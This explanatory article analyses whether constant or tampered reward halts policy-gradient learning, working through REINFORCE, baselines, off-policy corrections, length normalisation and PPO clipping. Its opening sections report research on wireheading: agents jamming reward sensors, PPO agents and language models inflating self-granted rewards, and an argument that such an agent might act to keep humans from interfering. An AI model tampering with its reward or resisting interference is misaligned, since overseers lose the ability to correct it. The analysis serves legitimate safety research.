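# Constant reward, baselines and vanishing policy-gradient updates

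## The claim that constant reward stops learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. It learns to collect more reward over time by adjusting the parameters of its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Policy-gradient methods work on those parameters directly. In the version that Sutton, McAllester and colleagues set out in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, the policy is represented separately from any estimate of how good a situation is, and each update moves the policy's parameters along the gradient of expected reward, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

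The claim that constant reward stops learning is partly right, but how much of it holds depends on details of the update that the usual verbal argument leaves out. If an agent gains control of its own reward signal and sets it to the maximum, it receives the same reward whatever it does. The signal then carries no information about which action to prefer. According to the argument, the agent therefore has nothing left to learn, and its policy stops changing.

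### Agents that control their reward

Researchers call it wireheading when an agent takes control of its reward signal instead of doing what its designers meant the signal to reward. The term goes back to experiments on rats. *What is wireheading*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how electrodes let the rats stimulate their own pleasure centres by pressing a button, and how some pressed it until they died of hunger or thirst.

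The standard example for machines is a chess program. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) imagine one that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one realises that it can alter its sensors so that they always report 1. In their formal model, an evaluator issues an "inner" reward based on the true state of the world, and this reward passes through a function before it reaches the agent. In a healthy system the function returns its input unchanged. After tampering it returns 1 for every input. This is pinned reward, which stays at its maximum whatever the agent does. The software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017) includes a grid with one special tile. After stepping on it, the agent can replace every later reward with the largest number the program can safely handle, about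 10¹⁶.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent might do this because it can never separate the reward from what the reward stands for. If people send a large reward to signal that something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute that.

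Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, doubts that trained agents would seize the button that delivers reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that an agent whose training reinforced putting trash away has acquired habits of putting trash away, and has no particular reason to go after the button. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that among policies with a sophisticated understanding of the world, those that choose actions for their expected reward will tend to outperform those that merely try to finish the task. He therefore expects training to select the reward-seeking policies.

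In experiments, at least some trained systems find the shortcut when it is within reach. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave agents a satiation signal that they could refill themselves. The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that reuses each batch of experience for several steps and clips changes in action probability. They wireheaded the signal in both tasks tried, even though its return was provably capped, and ended up worse off than without the signal. A modest penalty for refilling brought them back to the task. With language models, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) kept the self-grading procedure the same across conditions and varied whether the grades fed into reward. The models inflated their grades when the grades affected reward.

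None of this establishes what happens to learning after a machine wireheads, which matters for judging whether the machine is dangerous. *The Lebowski Theorem* makes the hopeful argument that a wireheaded machine would be harmless, because falsifying a sensor is faster and less risky than converting the solar system into whatever the sensor counts. *What is wireheading* says that the AI could stop doing anything, but that a powerful AI could instead act to keep people from interfering. Cohen and his colleagues lean heavily towards the second outcome. Under their assumptions, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

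Whether the agent is dangerous depends partly on whether the updates stop. If they stop, the agent keeps the dispositions it had when it took control of the reward signal, including any disposition to defend its access. If they continue, the policy keeps changing, but the task no longer guides those changes.

The formal work on wireheading cannot settle whether constant reward stops learning. The reinforcement learner in Everitt and Hutter's model is a planner. It estimates which states each action leads to and what reward each state will bring, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. It has no parameters that reward adjusts. A policy-gradient learner does, and Turner's essay is useful here even to readers who reject his forecast. He points out that in methods such as PPO, reward is primarily a quantity in an update rule. The effect of constant reward on such a learner can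 therefore be calculated from that rule, and describing the agent as "satisfied" does not help.

### One robot, two actions

The smallest useful example is a cleaning robot with one decision, to sweep or to wait. Its policy holds one adjustable score-like number, a logit, for each action, z₁ for sweeping and z₂ for waiting. The softmax function turns the two into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

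p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

Here p is the probability of sweeping, and waiting has the remaining 1 − p. Only the difference between the logits matters, so a single parameter will do:

x = z₁ − z₂ = ln(p / (1 − p))

This x is the log-odds of sweeping. The robot sweeps half the time at x = 0 and four times out of five at x ≈ 1.39. Raising x makes the robot more likely to sweep and less likely to wait.

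After acting, the robot collects rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. The return adds them up, usually with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Each of the robot's episodes consists of one decision and one reward, so the return equals the reward.

To learn, the robot needs to know which way to move x to make the action it just took more likely. The gradient of the log-probability of the sampled action supplies that, and its name is the score. For two actions it is very simple:

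score = 1 − p after sweeping, and −p after waiting

The score is large when the action was improbable and small when the policy already favoured it. In a neural network, the score is a list of numbers, one per parameter, but it has the same role.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, combined these pieces into the method that still underlies the field. He named it REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is a step size, α. The characteristic eligibility is the score. The offset reinforcement is the return minus a number b, the baseline:

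Δx = α × (R − b) × score

The update moves the parameter in the direction that makes the sampled action more likely if the return R exceeded the baseline b, and in the opposite direction if it fell short. The size of the move is proportional to the difference between R and b, or to the return itself when b = 0. The difference R − b, or an estimate of it, is called the advantage.

Williams required only that the baseline not depend on the action just sampled. He proved that the average update then points along the gradient of expected reward, whatever the baseline. The choice of baseline does affect how much individual updates vary around that average, so *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) defines the best constant baseline as the one that minimises the variance. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives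 the same reason for using a baseline, explaining that without one the estimates are noisy and learning can be slow.

Williams already considered a baseline that follows a running average of past rewards. Modern systems more often learn a function V that predicts the return from each state s, and use the prediction as the baseline. This function is the critic. In its simplest form it moves a fraction β of the way towards each return it observes:

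V(s) ← V(s) + β × (R − V(s))

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the combined procedure, in which the same error, R − V(s), corrects the critic and scales the policy's update. The policy's updates therefore get smaller as the critic's predictions improve.

For example, suppose the robot sweeps with probability 0.8 and α is 0.1. While the sensor works, sweeping earns 1 and waiting earns 0, so the robot's expected return is 0.8, and a well-trained critic predicts 0.8. Then the robot jams the sensor so that it reads 1 whether the robot sweeps or waits.

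| Situation | Change in x after sweeping | Change in x after waiting | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working sensor, baseline 0 | +0.020 | 0 | +0.016 |
| Working sensor, baseline 0.8 | +0.004 | +0.064 | +0.016 |
| Jammed sensor, baseline 0 | +0.020 | −0.080 | 0 |
| Jammed sensor, baseline 0.8 | +0.004 | −0.016 | 0 |
| Jammed sensor, baseline 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages weight each change by how often the robot takes the action that produces it. With a working sensor, both baselines give the same average change towards sweeping, as Williams's theorem requires, but they divide it very differently between the two actions.

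### Three statements that sound alike

"Learning stops" can mean that the expected gradient is zero, meaning that the updates average to zero over all the actions the policy might sample. This holds in every jammed row of the table because, when the returns are equal, the scores weighted by the actions' probabilities sum to zero. The same would be true of a sensor stuck at 0.3 or −1 instead of the maximum.

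The claim that every sampled update is zero is much stronger than the claim that the average update is zero. A learner applies the update for the action it took, not the average over actions. With a jammed sensor and no baseline, a robot that waits moves its log-odds by −0.08, which lowers its probability of sweeping from 0.80 to about 0.79. Had it swept, the probability would have risen slightly. Either update changes the policy, though neither reflects a difference in merit between the actions. Every update is zero only in the bottom row, where the baseline exactly equals the constant return. Just after the tampering, the critic still predicts 0.8, so the robot has not yet reached that condition.

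The third reading, that the agent does nothing, is about behaviour, and it doesn't follow from either of the others. If x is frozen at 1.39, the robot still sweeps four times out of five and waits the fifth. Fixed parameters fix the probabilities of actions in each state, but the agent still draws actions from those probabilities. A policy that frequently guards a power cable will guard it just as frequently once frozen. The claim that a blissful machine would sit idle therefore needs a further argument about what the policy was doing when it froze.

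This argument applies only when every action gives the same reward. An agent that merely has the option to wirehead can still get different rewards for different actions. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, by Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn, considers an agent that gets a reward of 10 for eating pizza and 100 for wireheading, and that already wireheads 99% of the time. In their simplified setting, PPO keeps raising the log-odds of wireheading without limit. This is consistent with the claim about constant reward, because the agent still occasionally eats pizza and gets less reward, and that difference drives further updates. The robot with the jammed sensor sees no such difference, because its tampering affects the reward for both actions. The tile in *AIXIjs* can create both situations in turn. At first, one choice gives far more reward than the rest, and after the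 agent has altered its sensors, every action gives the same reward.

It also matters whether anyone is still training the agent. During training, a program records rewards, then computes and applies the updates that might vanish. Once developers release a system with fixed parameters, no program computes updates. The system may still tamper with a reward display or a score counter if its policy leads it to. But its parameters would stay the same even if the counter were accurate, so the constant reward does not explain why they don't change.

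For an agent in training, the route from reward to a change in the policy is usually longer than the robot's one line of arithmetic, and constancy at one stage does not guarantee it at the next. Take a task with many steps, a pinned reward of 1 per step and a discount of 0.9. An action after which the episode runs for ten steps has a return of about 6.5, while an action that ends the episode at once has a return of 1. Constant reward has produced unequal returns, and the learner will come to prefer the longer episode. Equal returns, for their part, still produce nonzero advantages for as long as the baseline is off. Many programs then normalize the advantages: they subtract the mean of the batch and divide by its standard deviation. Multiplying the result by the scores gives the gradient estimate, and an optimizer, the routine that decides how far to move each parameter, converts the gradient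 into a step. Whether constant reward freezes a policy depends on what each link in this chain does with its input:

reward → return → advantage → normalized advantage → gradient → parameter step

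## When the expected gradient is exactly zero

The robot with the jammed sensor had an average update of zero whatever its baseline. The same holds for any policy whose probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters, and the proof takes four lines. Fix one state. Let π(a) be the probability of action a in that state, Σ the sum over all actions, ∇ the gradient with respect to the parameters, k a return that is the same after every action, and b the baseline:

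1. Σ π(a) = 1
2. Σ ∇π(a) = 0
3. Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = 0
4. Σ π(a) (k − b) ∇log π(a) = (k − b) × 0 = 0

Line 1 is true of any set of probabilities. The sum stays at 1 however the parameters change, so its gradient is zero, which gives line 2. Line 3 rewrites each term of line 2 using ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a). Its left-hand side is the score averaged over actions sampled from the policy. For the robot, this average is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p), which is zero. In line 4, k − b is the same for every action, so it factors out of the sum.

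Both k and b can differ from state to state, because the proof treats each state separately. The returns can also be random, as long as their average is the same for every action. Williams's theorem about baselines is another form of the same fact, because subtracting b from every return changes the average update by −b times the expected score, which is zero.

The proof holds only if every action leads to the same expected return, the actions come from the current policy, and the score is weighted only by k − b. Ordinary training setups break each of these conditions while the reward is at its maximum.

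### Constant reward, unequal returns

Suppose the robot works a shift of fixed length and collects a reward of 1 at every step. With n steps left, including the present one, the rewards still to come add up to

1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

This return falls as the shift nears its end, but at any given step it is the same whichever action is taken. The identity therefore applies at each step, and the expected gradient is zero.

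If the task never ends, the return no longer depends on time either. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, it is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in every state. According to a lemma in *Relative Value Learning* (2026), adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises the value of every state by c and leaves all advantages unchanged. With γ = 0.99 and c = 100, the added reward is 1, so changing a constant reward from 0 to 1 raises every state's value by 100 without favouring any action.

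Adding a constant to the reward can still disrupt training when some actions are better than others. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) tested this with agents trained with PPO. In the standard implementation, the critic and the policy share one limit on the size of an update. The constant moved the critic's target far from its predictions, and the resulting large errors used up the shared limit, so the policy learned very little. To avoid this, the researchers had to separate the two networks and give each its own limit.

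A constant reward can produce a nonzero expected gradient if an action can end the episode. Suppose the robot chooses once between stopping, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and carrying on for ever with a reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the returns are 1 and 100. If p is the probability of carrying on, the expected gradient in x is p(1 − p) × 99, or about 25 at p = 0.5. With a working sensor that gave 1 for sweeping and 0 for waiting, the gradient would be 0.25 at the same p. The constant reward therefore produces a gradient about a hundred times as strong as the original task did, and following it makes the robot more likely to carry on.

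*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward-learning algorithms, includes a constant-reward task in which the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. In one version every reward is +1, and the best policy is never to end the episode early. In the other every reward is −1, and the best policy is to end it at once. If every reward were 0, all policies would be equally good. The value of the constant drops out of the four-line proof, but it determines the best policy when episodes can end early.

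The theory of reward shaping, which studies what one can add to a reward without changing the best policy, gives the same answer. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that adding a constant c to every reward amounts to giving every state a "potential" of c/(γ − 1). Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if terminal states have a potential of zero, so in tasks that end, the constant can change which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that adding the constant shouldn't be called a uniform shift, since the terminal state cannot shift with the others.

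This effect appears in generative adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier that compares the agent with an expert supplies the reward, and the designer's choice of formula can make that reward always positive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested always-positive rewards in several small simulated environments. The agents failed to learn the task in all of them, and every episode ran to the time limit. The rewards were not constant, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect, but it shows that the incentive to survive can outweigh the reward differences meant to teach the task.

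### Reward pinned only on the usual path

A reward can look constant merely because the agent hardly ever does anything that would change it. Suppose action A keeps the sensor jammed and earns 1, while action B frees it and earns 0. With p now the probability of A, the expected gradient in x is

p × 1 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0 × (−p) = p(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.25, and at p = 0.999 it is about 0.001. It stays above zero as long as B has any probability. But at p = 0.999 the agent takes B about once in 1,000 samples, so a batch of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no B. The reward log from such a batch is identical to that of an agent that receives the same reward for both actions.

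The policy also slows down long before it stops. At a step size of 0.1, following the average update from p = 0.5 takes about 10,000 updates to reach 0.999, and another 90,000 to reach 0.9999. The log-odds are still rising at that point, but the action probabilities change so little over a few thousand updates that someone watching them could reasonably call the policy frozen.

Line 3 of the proof explains why rewards that vary little give small gradients. Since the average score is zero, the expected gradient equals the covariance between return and score, and a quantity that barely varies cannot have a large covariance with anything bounded. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a version of this for language models, where one "action" is a whole answer to a prompt. With rewards between −1 and 1,

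size of the expected gradient ≤ 6 × L × J × STD^(2/3)

L is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. J is the largest sensitivity of the network's logits to its parameters. STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the answers the model would give to that prompt. If STD is zero, so is the gradient, whether the reward is high or low.

The covariance also gives a simpler bound. In such a model the score's length is at most √2 × L × J, so the gradient is at most √2 × L × J × STD. Both bounds are only upper limits, so a large STD does not guarantee a large gradient. The bounds can also be far above the true gradient. For actions A and B at p = 0.999, STD is about 0.032, and with L = J = 1 the bounds are 0.6 and 0.045, while the true gradient is 0.001.

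Razin and his colleagues studied models that get stuck at a low reward because all their likely answers score equally badly, which is close to the reverse of wireheading. They used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by present standards. In three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, they found many prompts with this problem, and reinforcement learning did little to improve the models' answers to them. Higher learning rates did not solve the problem. It helped to add a short phase of supervised training on example answers, which does not depend on the model finding a better answer by itself. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all of them.

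Razin's later paper with different co-authors, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), deals more directly with rewards that differ only on answers the policy rarely gives. It shows that an answer's contribution to the gradient is its advantage multiplied by its probability, so rare answers matter little even when the learner computes the exact gradient over all answers instead of sampling them. The paper proves that two reward functions that differ only on sufficiently improbable answers yield nearly the same policy up to any chosen time. In the sensor example, a reward pinned for both actions and a reward pinned only for A would train almost the same policy for a while. However, the probability that counts as "sufficiently improbable" shrinks exponentially as the chosen time grows, so the theorem guarantees little about long training runs. It also covers only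 a simplified class of policies facing a single prompt.

### Data from another policy

So far the actions have come from the policy being trained. In practice they often come from an older copy of it, because answer generation and parameter updates run in parallel on different machines, or because developers want to reuse expensive data. Researchers call such training off-policy.

Suppose the robot's data come from a policy that swept with probability q, while the current policy sweeps with probability p. The average score is then

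q(1 − p) + (1 − q)(−p) = q − p

and a constant return k changes x by α(k − b)(q − p) on average. With k = 1 and no baseline, p moves towards q and settles there. The constant reward has turned into an instruction to imitate the data. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, derive the general form. They split the loss into terms that measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another that is zero only when the two coincide. For a constant positive reward, all that remains is k − b times the divergence of the policy from the data, plus a constant.

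The baseline, harmless when the robot learns from its own current actions, now determines where the policy ends up. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the limits for a softmax policy with one logit per answer. Putting a constant reward into their formulas gives these results:

| Baseline | Where the robot's policy goes |
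|---|---|
| Below the constant reward | To the data policy, p = q |
| Equal to it | Nowhere; p stays where it started |
| Above it | Away from q, towards p = 0 or p = 1 |

The last row follows from the sign of k − b. When the baseline exceeds the reward, k − b is negative for every sampled action, so the update pushes the policy away from whatever actions the data contain.

Arnal and colleagues recommend keeping the baseline somewhat below the average reward when the data are off-policy, arguing that a model has less to learn from failures it would not have made itself. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline in this way is the same as adding a term that imitates an older version of the model. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, reach the same decomposition and defend the extra term as a form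 of caution, since it keeps the policy near actions that the data cover. That seems a good reason to use it on a real task, but under a constant reward only the imitation term is left. Designers can also raise the baseline. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the weights for a baseline raised by δ. When every answer in the batch has succeeded, each gets a weight of −δ, so off-policy training would push the model away from a batch of perfect answers.

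Importance weighting, a standard correction, multiplies each sample by π(a)/μ(a), where μ is the policy that produced the data. Since μ(a) × π(a)/μ(a) = π(a), line 3 of the proof applies again and the expected gradient is again zero. But for a long answer, the weight is a product of one ratio per token, and its variance typically grows exponentially with length. Cao and colleagues therefore consider the full correction impractical for language models.

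They also analyse a penalty that many developers use to keep a language model close to a reference model. The trainer subtracts λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward of each answer y, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and π_ref is the reference model. At the best policy, the penalised return is the same for every answer. If the reward is constant, this requires π(y)/π_ref(y) to be the same for every answer, so the two models must be identical. Even with perfectly fresh data, a constant reward would therefore let the penalty pull the model back to the reference, gradually undoing what the model had learned in training.

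### Dividing by the length of the answer

Programs that train language models often average the loss over the tokens of each answer, so that an answer y of length |y| enters with weight 1/|y|. This looks like bookkeeping, but it changes what the update climbs. For any quantity f(y) that does not depend on the parameters,

Σ π(y) f(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ f(y) ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) f(y)

The right-hand side is the gradient of the expected value of f. If every answer has the same advantage A = k − b and we divide by the answer's length |y|, then f(y) = A/|y|, and the update follows the gradient of A times the expected value of 1/|y|. This shifts the policy towards short answers if A is positive and long ones if A is negative.

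Suppose a model chooses between an answer of 100 tokens and one of 400, each with probability 0.5. Both have reward 1, and there is no baseline. The weights are the reciprocals of the lengths, 0.01 and 0.0025, so the expected gradient towards the short answer is 0.25 × 0.0075, or about 0.0019. This gradient is small, but no opposing gradient offsets it, because both answers receive the same reward.

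*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the mean reward for a group of answers to the same prompt. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are zero, so dividing by length has no effect. PPO is more susceptible to the bias because its baseline comes from a critic whose estimates may lag behind the reward. The paper examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO for language models and found that all of them divide by length, although the published PPO objective does not. Dividing by a fixed number instead, such as the maximum permitted length, removes the bias.

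The nearest experimental evidence comes from models trained only on their correct answers, all of which carry the same positive weight. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), such a model produced shorter outputs than one trained on correct and incorrect answers together. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that answers also get progressively shorter in a GRPO variant where correct answers dominate the gradient of a step. Neither result is quite a test of constant reward, because discarding wrong answers amounts to giving them a reward of zero, so the training still favours correctness as well as brevity. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers only with training on incorrect answers only and found the same performance trends after removing the division by length, which suggests that the bias mainly affects answer length.

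### Clipping in later passes over a batch

Because PPO reuses each batch, the data are already slightly off-policy after the first step. PPO corrects for this with the ratio π(a)/π_old(a), where π_old is the policy that produced the batch, and applies its clip to that ratio. For a positive advantage A, the ratio stops counting above 1 + c, where c is the clip range, often 0.2. If A is the same for every action, the objective that PPO climbs is, on average,

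Σ π_old(a) × A × min(π(a)/π_old(a), 1 + c) = A × Σ min(π(a), (1 + c) π_old(a))

Without the clip, the right-hand side would be A × Σ π(a) = A, which is constant, so its gradient is zero for every policy. With the clip, the objective equals A minus A times the total probability above the ceilings (1 + c)π_old(a). Its gradient is still zero at the first step, when every ratio is 1, but becomes nonzero as soon as some action's probability exceeds its ceiling. This can happen through sampling noise or because an update for another prompt changed shared parameters.

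If the robot swept with probability 0.5 when it collected the batch, the ceiling for sweeping is 0.6. Suppose p has since drifted to 0.7. The sum is then 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and its gradient in x is −p(1 − p) = −0.21. Multiplied by A, this gradient pushes the probability of sweeping back towards 0.6. Razin and colleagues' bound for PPO allows for such effects with an additional term that is zero at the start of each round and grows with the distance between the current policy and the one that produced the batch.

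The clip restrains rare actions more than common ones. An action with probability 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which it can never reach, while one with probability 0.1 has a ceiling of 0.12. Rare actions that become more likely are therefore pushed back down, while the dominant action's probability can grow freely. Over many batches this should narrow the policy, even though the reward favours no action.

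Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this narrowing through entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. To first order in the step size, they split the change in entropy into an unclipped part, a part from the lower clip on negative advantages, and a part from the upper clip on positive ones. For a constant positive advantage, the first two parts are zero, leaving only the part from the upper clip. They prove that this part lowers entropy, with high probability, if a single token holds nearly all the probability at a given position. Language models fit this condition fairly well. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model working on school mathematics, one token had at least 99% of the probability at 63% of positions before training, and at 86% after 360 steps.

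Their experiments used random rewards instead of constant ones, so advantages were both positive and negative, and both clips were active. With the usual symmetric range of 0.2, entropy fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, although the rewards contained no information about the answers. When the researchers removed only the upper clip in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, entropy rose. In a freshly initialised model, whose probabilities are close to uniform, entropy stayed roughly constant.

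## REINFORCE without a baseline

With the sensor jammed at 1 and no baseline, every update changes the robot's policy, even though the updates average to zero over all possible runs. Within a single run the changes don't cancel, so the policy can end up far from where it started.

### A single update

Suppose the robot stores both of its logits, z₁ for sweeping and z₂ for waiting, as most programs do. After the robot sweeps, z₁ rises by αR(1 − p) and z₂ falls by the same amount. Their difference x moves twice as far as it would if x were the only parameter, which has the same effect as doubling α:

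Δx = +2αR(1 − p) after sweeping

Δx = −2αRp after waiting

With α = 0.1, R = 1 and p = 0.9, sweeping moves x by +0.02 and waiting moves it by −0.18. The robot sweeps nine times out of ten, so the average change in x is 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.

With the reward fixed at 1 and no baseline, every update makes the action the robot took more likely, regardless of how good it was. A sweep raises the probability of sweeping from 0.900 to 0.902, and a wait raises the probability of waiting from 0.100 to 0.117. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this committal behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction*. It occurs whenever the return exceeds the baseline, while a baseline above the return makes the sampled action less likely.

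Because the mean is zero, the variance of the update is just its average squared size:

variance of Δx = (2α)² × R² × p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is the Fisher information, the average squared score, which measures how much one sampled action reveals about x. At p = 0.9 the variance is 0.0036, so a typical step is about 0.06. With a working sensor, the average step towards sweeping would be 0.018, so the typical random step with the jammed sensor is more than three times as large as the systematic step in the real task. The random steps are largest at p = 0.5, where they are typically 0.1, and shrink to about 0.006 at p = 0.999.

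Programs usually average the update over a batch of N samples. If the robot swept n times in the batch, the average simplifies to

Δx = 2αR(n/N − p)

Constant reward therefore moves the policy towards the action frequencies in its latest batch. If 93 of 100 actions were sweeps when p was 0.9, x rises by 0.006. Averaging over N actions divides the variance of the step by N, so a batch of 100 reduces the typical step from 0.06 to 0.006 but does not eliminate it. The target is the current policy plus a sampling error, so it changes with every batch, whereas with data from an older policy the target was fixed at that older policy.

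### Derivation: the policy never settles

Under constant reward, the successive values of x form a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. A gambler's wealth in a fair game is the usual example. The long-run behaviour of the robot follows from the update rule and one standard theorem:

1. Each step is at most 2αR in size, which is 0.2 here. A martingale with bounded steps has only two possible fates, apart from cases of probability zero. It converges to a finite value, or it passes every upper level and every lower level infinitely often.
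2. If x converged to a finite value, its steps would have to shrink to zero.
3. Near a finite value of x, p stays clear of both 0 and 1, so neither 2αR(1 − p) nor 2αRp can shrink to zero. Convergence is therefore impossible.
4. That leaves the other fate. The probability of sweeping comes as close as you like to 1, then as close as you like to 0, and back again, without end.

The robot becomes almost certain to sweep, then almost certain to wait, then almost certain to sweep again, although neither action ever earned more than the other. The argument works for any nonzero constant advantage. With a sensor stuck at −1, each update would lower the probability of the action just taken, and the policy would still swing between the extremes. The policy keeps moving because the updates do not vanish, whatever their direction.

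By the fair-game property, the chance that x reaches the higher of two levels first is its starting distance from the lower level divided by the distance between the levels. At p = 0.9, x is 2.20, and the levels for 99.9% certainty of sweeping and of waiting are +6.91 and −6.91. The robot therefore reaches 99.9% certainty of sweeping before 99.9% certainty of waiting with probability 9.10/13.81, or about 66%. In the other third of runs, a robot that started out sweeping 90% of the time ends up almost always waiting.

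In a continuous approximation, the walk takes about 52,000 updates on average to reach either level. This time is proportional to N/α², so a batch of 100 would raise it to about 5 million updates, and cutting α tenfold would multiply it by another 100. In a training run with large batches and small steps, the walk may be too slow to notice.

Near the extremes, x hardly moves. If the less likely action has probability q, x takes roughly 1/(4α²R²q) updates to change by one unit. That is 25,000 updates at q = 0.001 and 25 million at q = 0.000001. Since the walk keeps reaching more extreme values, its stays near the extremes get longer without limit.

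The average time to return from near-certainty to p = 0.5 is infinite, even though the return is sure to happen. If x starts at a level L above zero, the probability that it reaches a higher level B before returning to zero is about L/B. At B the robot chooses to wait only about once in eᴮ actions, and x cannot come down until it does. The average return time is therefore at least about (L/B) × eᴮ, and this lower bound grows without limit as B increases.

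A bound on the time that the policy spends undecided takes three more steps:

1. The average of eˣ + e⁻ˣ grows by at most a fixed amount per update, because its growth is proportional to p(1 − p), which shrinks as fast as the larger exponential grows. After T updates, x is therefore rarely much further from zero than ln T.
2. The average of x² grows at each update by the variance, which is 4α²R² times the average of p(1 − p).
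3. The average of x² after T updates is at most about (ln T)², so the sum of p(1 − p) over those updates is on average at most about (ln T)²/(4α²R²).

For a robot that starts at p = 0.5 with α = 0.1 and R = 1, filling in the constants shows that p is between 0.1 and 0.9 for an average of fewer than 29,000 of the first million updates, and fewer than 81,000 of the first billion. Someone who inspected such a policy late in training would almost always find it nearly deterministic, and could easily conclude that it had learned something or had frozen.

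On a real computer, rounding can end the walk. Single precision stores a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 as exactly 1, which makes the score of the likely action exactly zero. With α = 0.1 and a reward of 1, the robot would typically need more than a billion updates to reach that point. With the reward of about 10¹⁶ that the AIXIjs agent can give itself, it would need only one. A very large pinned reward can therefore leave a learner without a baseline stuck on whichever action it happened to sample.

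### Every action comes back

The derivation covers two actions. For any finite number of actions, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Small steps no more*, prove that softmax REINFORCE without a baseline samples at least two actions infinitely often, whatever its constant step size. Their proof assumes the opposite and finds a contradiction. Suppose that from some time on the learner samples only action i:

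1. The learner samples every other action only finitely often. An extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, then implies that the probabilities it gives those actions add up to a finite total over all time.
2. Each time the learner samples i, the logit of i moves in proportion to the combined probability of the other actions. Those moves also add up to a finite total, so the logit of i stays bounded.
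3. The other logits stay bounded for similar reasons. If all the logits stay bounded, every action keeps at least some fixed minimum probability.
4. Probabilities above a fixed minimum add up to infinity, which contradicts step 1.

The result about sampling also holds under constant reward, because the four steps require only a finite set of actions, bounded rewards and a constant step size. The paper's main theorem, that the learner ends up choosing the best action, doesn't apply to a jammed sensor, because it assumes that no two actions have the same average reward.

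*REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate* (Robertson, Chu and colleagues, 2025) strengthens this result by proving that the learner samples every action infinitely often, rather than only two, and by dropping the assumption of distinct average rewards. It also extends the analysis to tasks with several steps and a fixed horizon. Under constant reward every policy is optimal, so the convergence in the title doesn't restrict where the policy goes or require it to settle.

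Earlier guarantees were weaker when the reward was nearly constant. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proved convergence to the best action for sufficiently small constant step sizes in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*. The permitted step size shrinks with the square of the gap between average rewards, so no step size qualifies when the rewards are equal.

An action that is sampled infinitely often can still go unsampled for a long time. *Small steps no more* includes a simulation with four actions whose average rewards were 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. The earlier theorem would have required a step size below about 0.00007 for this problem. The simulation used step sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with ten runs of a million updates for each. All the runs with step sizes of 1 and 10 converged quickly on the best action. One of the ten runs at 100 and three of the ten at 1,000 were still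 far from the best reward at the end. These runs had moved almost all of their probability to a worse action and had not yet drawn the rare samples that could bring them back. Another run at 100 made almost no progress for a long time and then recovered.

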